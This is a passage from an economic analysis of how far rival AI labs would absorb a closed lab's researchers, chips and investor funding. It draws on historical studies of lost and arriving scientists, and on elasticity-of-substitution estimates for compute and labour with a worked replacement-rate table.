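A researcher who leaves a closed lab takes their ideas to a new employer, so the effect on the field should be smaller. But labs keep much of their work secret, and former colleagues who join different rivals can no longer share it. The study is therefore more informative about the effect of breaking up a team than about the effect of losing one person's knowledge.

Outsiders may also fill the gap. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay and two colleagues studied whole subfields after the early deaths of 452 star scientists. The stars' collaborators published fewer papers in the subfield, but scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more, and an unusually large share of these extra papers became highly cited. The star's dominance had apparently kept some of these outsiders away. A leading AI lab could similarly discourage others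 from working on rival approaches, although its exit from the market would leave behind customers as well as ideas.

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) studies the opposite case, a sudden arrival. After 1992, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and roughly a third of them settled in the United States. Soviet mathematicians had been strong in some fields and nearly absent from others, so Borjas and Doran could compare Americans whose work overlapped with Soviet work to those whose work did not. Americans with more overlap published less, more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing, and were less likely to write a highly cited paper. The newcomers' papers roughly offset the drop in American output, so the total hardly grew.

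The number of university posts and journal pages did not rise with the number of mathematicians. Similarly, new recruits at an AI lab with a fixed number of chips could compete with existing staff for chances to run experiments.

*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the loss of people with the loss of equipment in German universities, using the Nazi dismissal of scientists and the later Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10 per cent of its buildings. The effect of losing scientists persisted for decades, while the effect of losing buildings faded. AI research depends much more on equipment than science did in the 1930s, so the relative sizes may not carry over, but the finding is still a reason to measure the two inputs separately.

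Moves between AI labs suggest where a closed lab's staff might go. In summer 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new lab, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. One would expect such offers if labs were bidding for a nearly fixed number of people. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. In January 2026 two founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up whose leaders had mostly come from OpenAI, returned to OpenAI.

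Such career records could give a diversion ratio for staff, similar to the one for customers. The main weakness is that people who change jobs by choice differ from those who would have to leave if the lab closed. SignalFire found that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's employees stayed for at least two years, and some of them may be there because of its safety mission. If Anthropic stopped on safety grounds, those employees might not want to join a rival that carried on.

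### Investors who back several labs

Money is the hardest of the three inputs to trace. An investor who would have bought shares in one lab might buy shares in another, invest in a different industry or keep the cash. The total available to AI is less fixed than this year's supply of chips, because companies can also borrow or use their profits.

Many investors already back competing labs. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank put $110 billion into OpenAI in February 2026, and Amazon and Nvidia also invest in Anthropic, which raised $30 billion the same month. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), most institutional investors will in effect hold a share of all the large AI companies. If one lab disappeared, an investor with a fixed budget for AI would hold more of the rest, so the replacement rate for that money would be 1.

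Google is an unusual investor in Anthropic because it owns a competing lab. Fortune (2026) lists it with Amazon among the early investors likely to gain most from Anthropic's share sale. If Anthropic stopped, Google could invest in its own models instead. Other investors might become less willing to fund any lab, especially if Anthropic stopped because it thought the technology was too dangerous.

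Much of Anthropic's funding is also tied to its purchases. Amazon had invested $18 billion by October, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud service by 2036 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option*, 2026). Anthropic can draw on one of Amazon's credit lines only as Amazon delivers computing capacity (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). The chip company Broadcom is providing up to $42 billion in notes to cover rent on chips. The 9 per cent interest on the notes accumulates instead of falling due in cash (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026).

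A supplier offers this kind of credit to sell its product, so the money does not come from a general pool that rivals could draw on if Anthropic left. But Broadcom would then have chips to sell to someone else, and might offer that customer similar terms. Whether the funding would go to a rival therefore depends largely on the market for chips.

Anthropic's securities filing helps with one part of the calculation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. If it stopped, it could in principle return most of its investors' money, but it would first have to settle commitments for computing capacity, which he puts at about $800 billion.

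No study yet seems to have measured how far funding for one lab displaces funding for another. A researcher would need a case where one lab's funding changed for a reason unrelated to the prospects of AI in general. Optimism about AI increases every lab's funding at once, so OpenAI and Anthropic can both raise record sums in the same month even if each dollar for one reduces the other's funding by 50 cents. There are also only a few large funding rounds each year, and investors agree the terms in private.

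Funds with a limit on how much they may hold in private companies could provide some evidence. A fund close to its limit that buys shares in one lab has to buy less of others, while a fund with plenty of room does not. Comparing the two would show displacement within funds, but would leave out chipmakers and cloud companies, which supply much of the money.

### When rivals take the inputs but not the progress

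Even if rivals took over all of a lab's chips and researchers, they might not replace all of its progress, because the mix of inputs matters as well as the amount. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If the cost of researchers rises by 1 per cent relative to chips and labs respond by using 2 per cent more chips per researcher, the elasticity is 2. The two inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1, which means a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other, and complements when it is below 1. At 0, a lab needs them in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra chips add nothing.

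Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for AI research. They assumed that chips (K) and researchers (H) combine into research effort as follows:

effort = [γ × K^r + (1 − γ) × H^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution and γ is the weight on chips. A lab that keeps its costs down will choose its mix so that:

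ln(K/H) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing) + a constant

The elasticity is therefore the slope of a line relating computing power per employee to wages relative to the price of computing. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper, the labs used much more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which indicates that computing and labor are easy to substitute for each other.

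They then counted experiments near the size of a lab's best model instead of raw computing power, because experiments need more computing power as models grow. A lab that doubles its research chips but also trains a model twice as large can't run any more of these experiments. This change lowered the estimated elasticity to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which makes experiments and researchers close to perfect complements.

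The data are not enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how a lab divides its chips, which put OpenAI's research spending in 2024 at a third of its training spending, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. The second estimate therefore mostly reflects how headcount changed with wages and prices, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites their work as a reason to think a shortage of chips for experiments could hold back progress, but its own model leaves experiments out.

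The consequences are large. Suppose labs A and B each have 100 researchers and 100 units of chips for research, with equal weight on both inputs. Lab A closes and lab B hires all its researchers. Any of A's chips that B does not get go to other companies, which use them to serve customers. The table shows how much of A's research effort B replaces.

| What B takes from A | Elasticity of 0 | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 2.58 |
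|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers, no chips | 0% | 41% | 47% |
| All researchers, half the chips | 50% | 73% | 74% |
| All researchers, all chips | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In all nine cases, every researcher has a new job and every chip has a new user, yet the replacement rate for research effort ranges from 0 to 100 per cent. An elasticity of 1 gives nearly the same results as one of 2.58, so the disagreement between the two estimates matters mainly if the true value is well below 1.

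Experience in China seems to favour easier substitution, but it does not show that researchers alone can make up for missing chips. AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that the chip controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, although they may have made it harder to serve many users. Chinese developers responded to scarce hardware with more efficient models and software, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). However, DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules then in force, and Chinese labs could also learn from foreign models.

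Research also does not speed up in proportion to the resources put into it. If quadrupling resources only doubles the speed, as Gan assumes for computing power, a lab that takes over all of an equal rival's chips and staff works about 41 per cent faster. If each lab had a speed of 1, the total falls from 2 to 1.41, so only 41 per cent of the lost research is replaced. But if the two labs were equally advanced and had kept their discoveries secret, the closure would make the best model in the world improve 41 per cent faster, even though it reduced the total amount of research.
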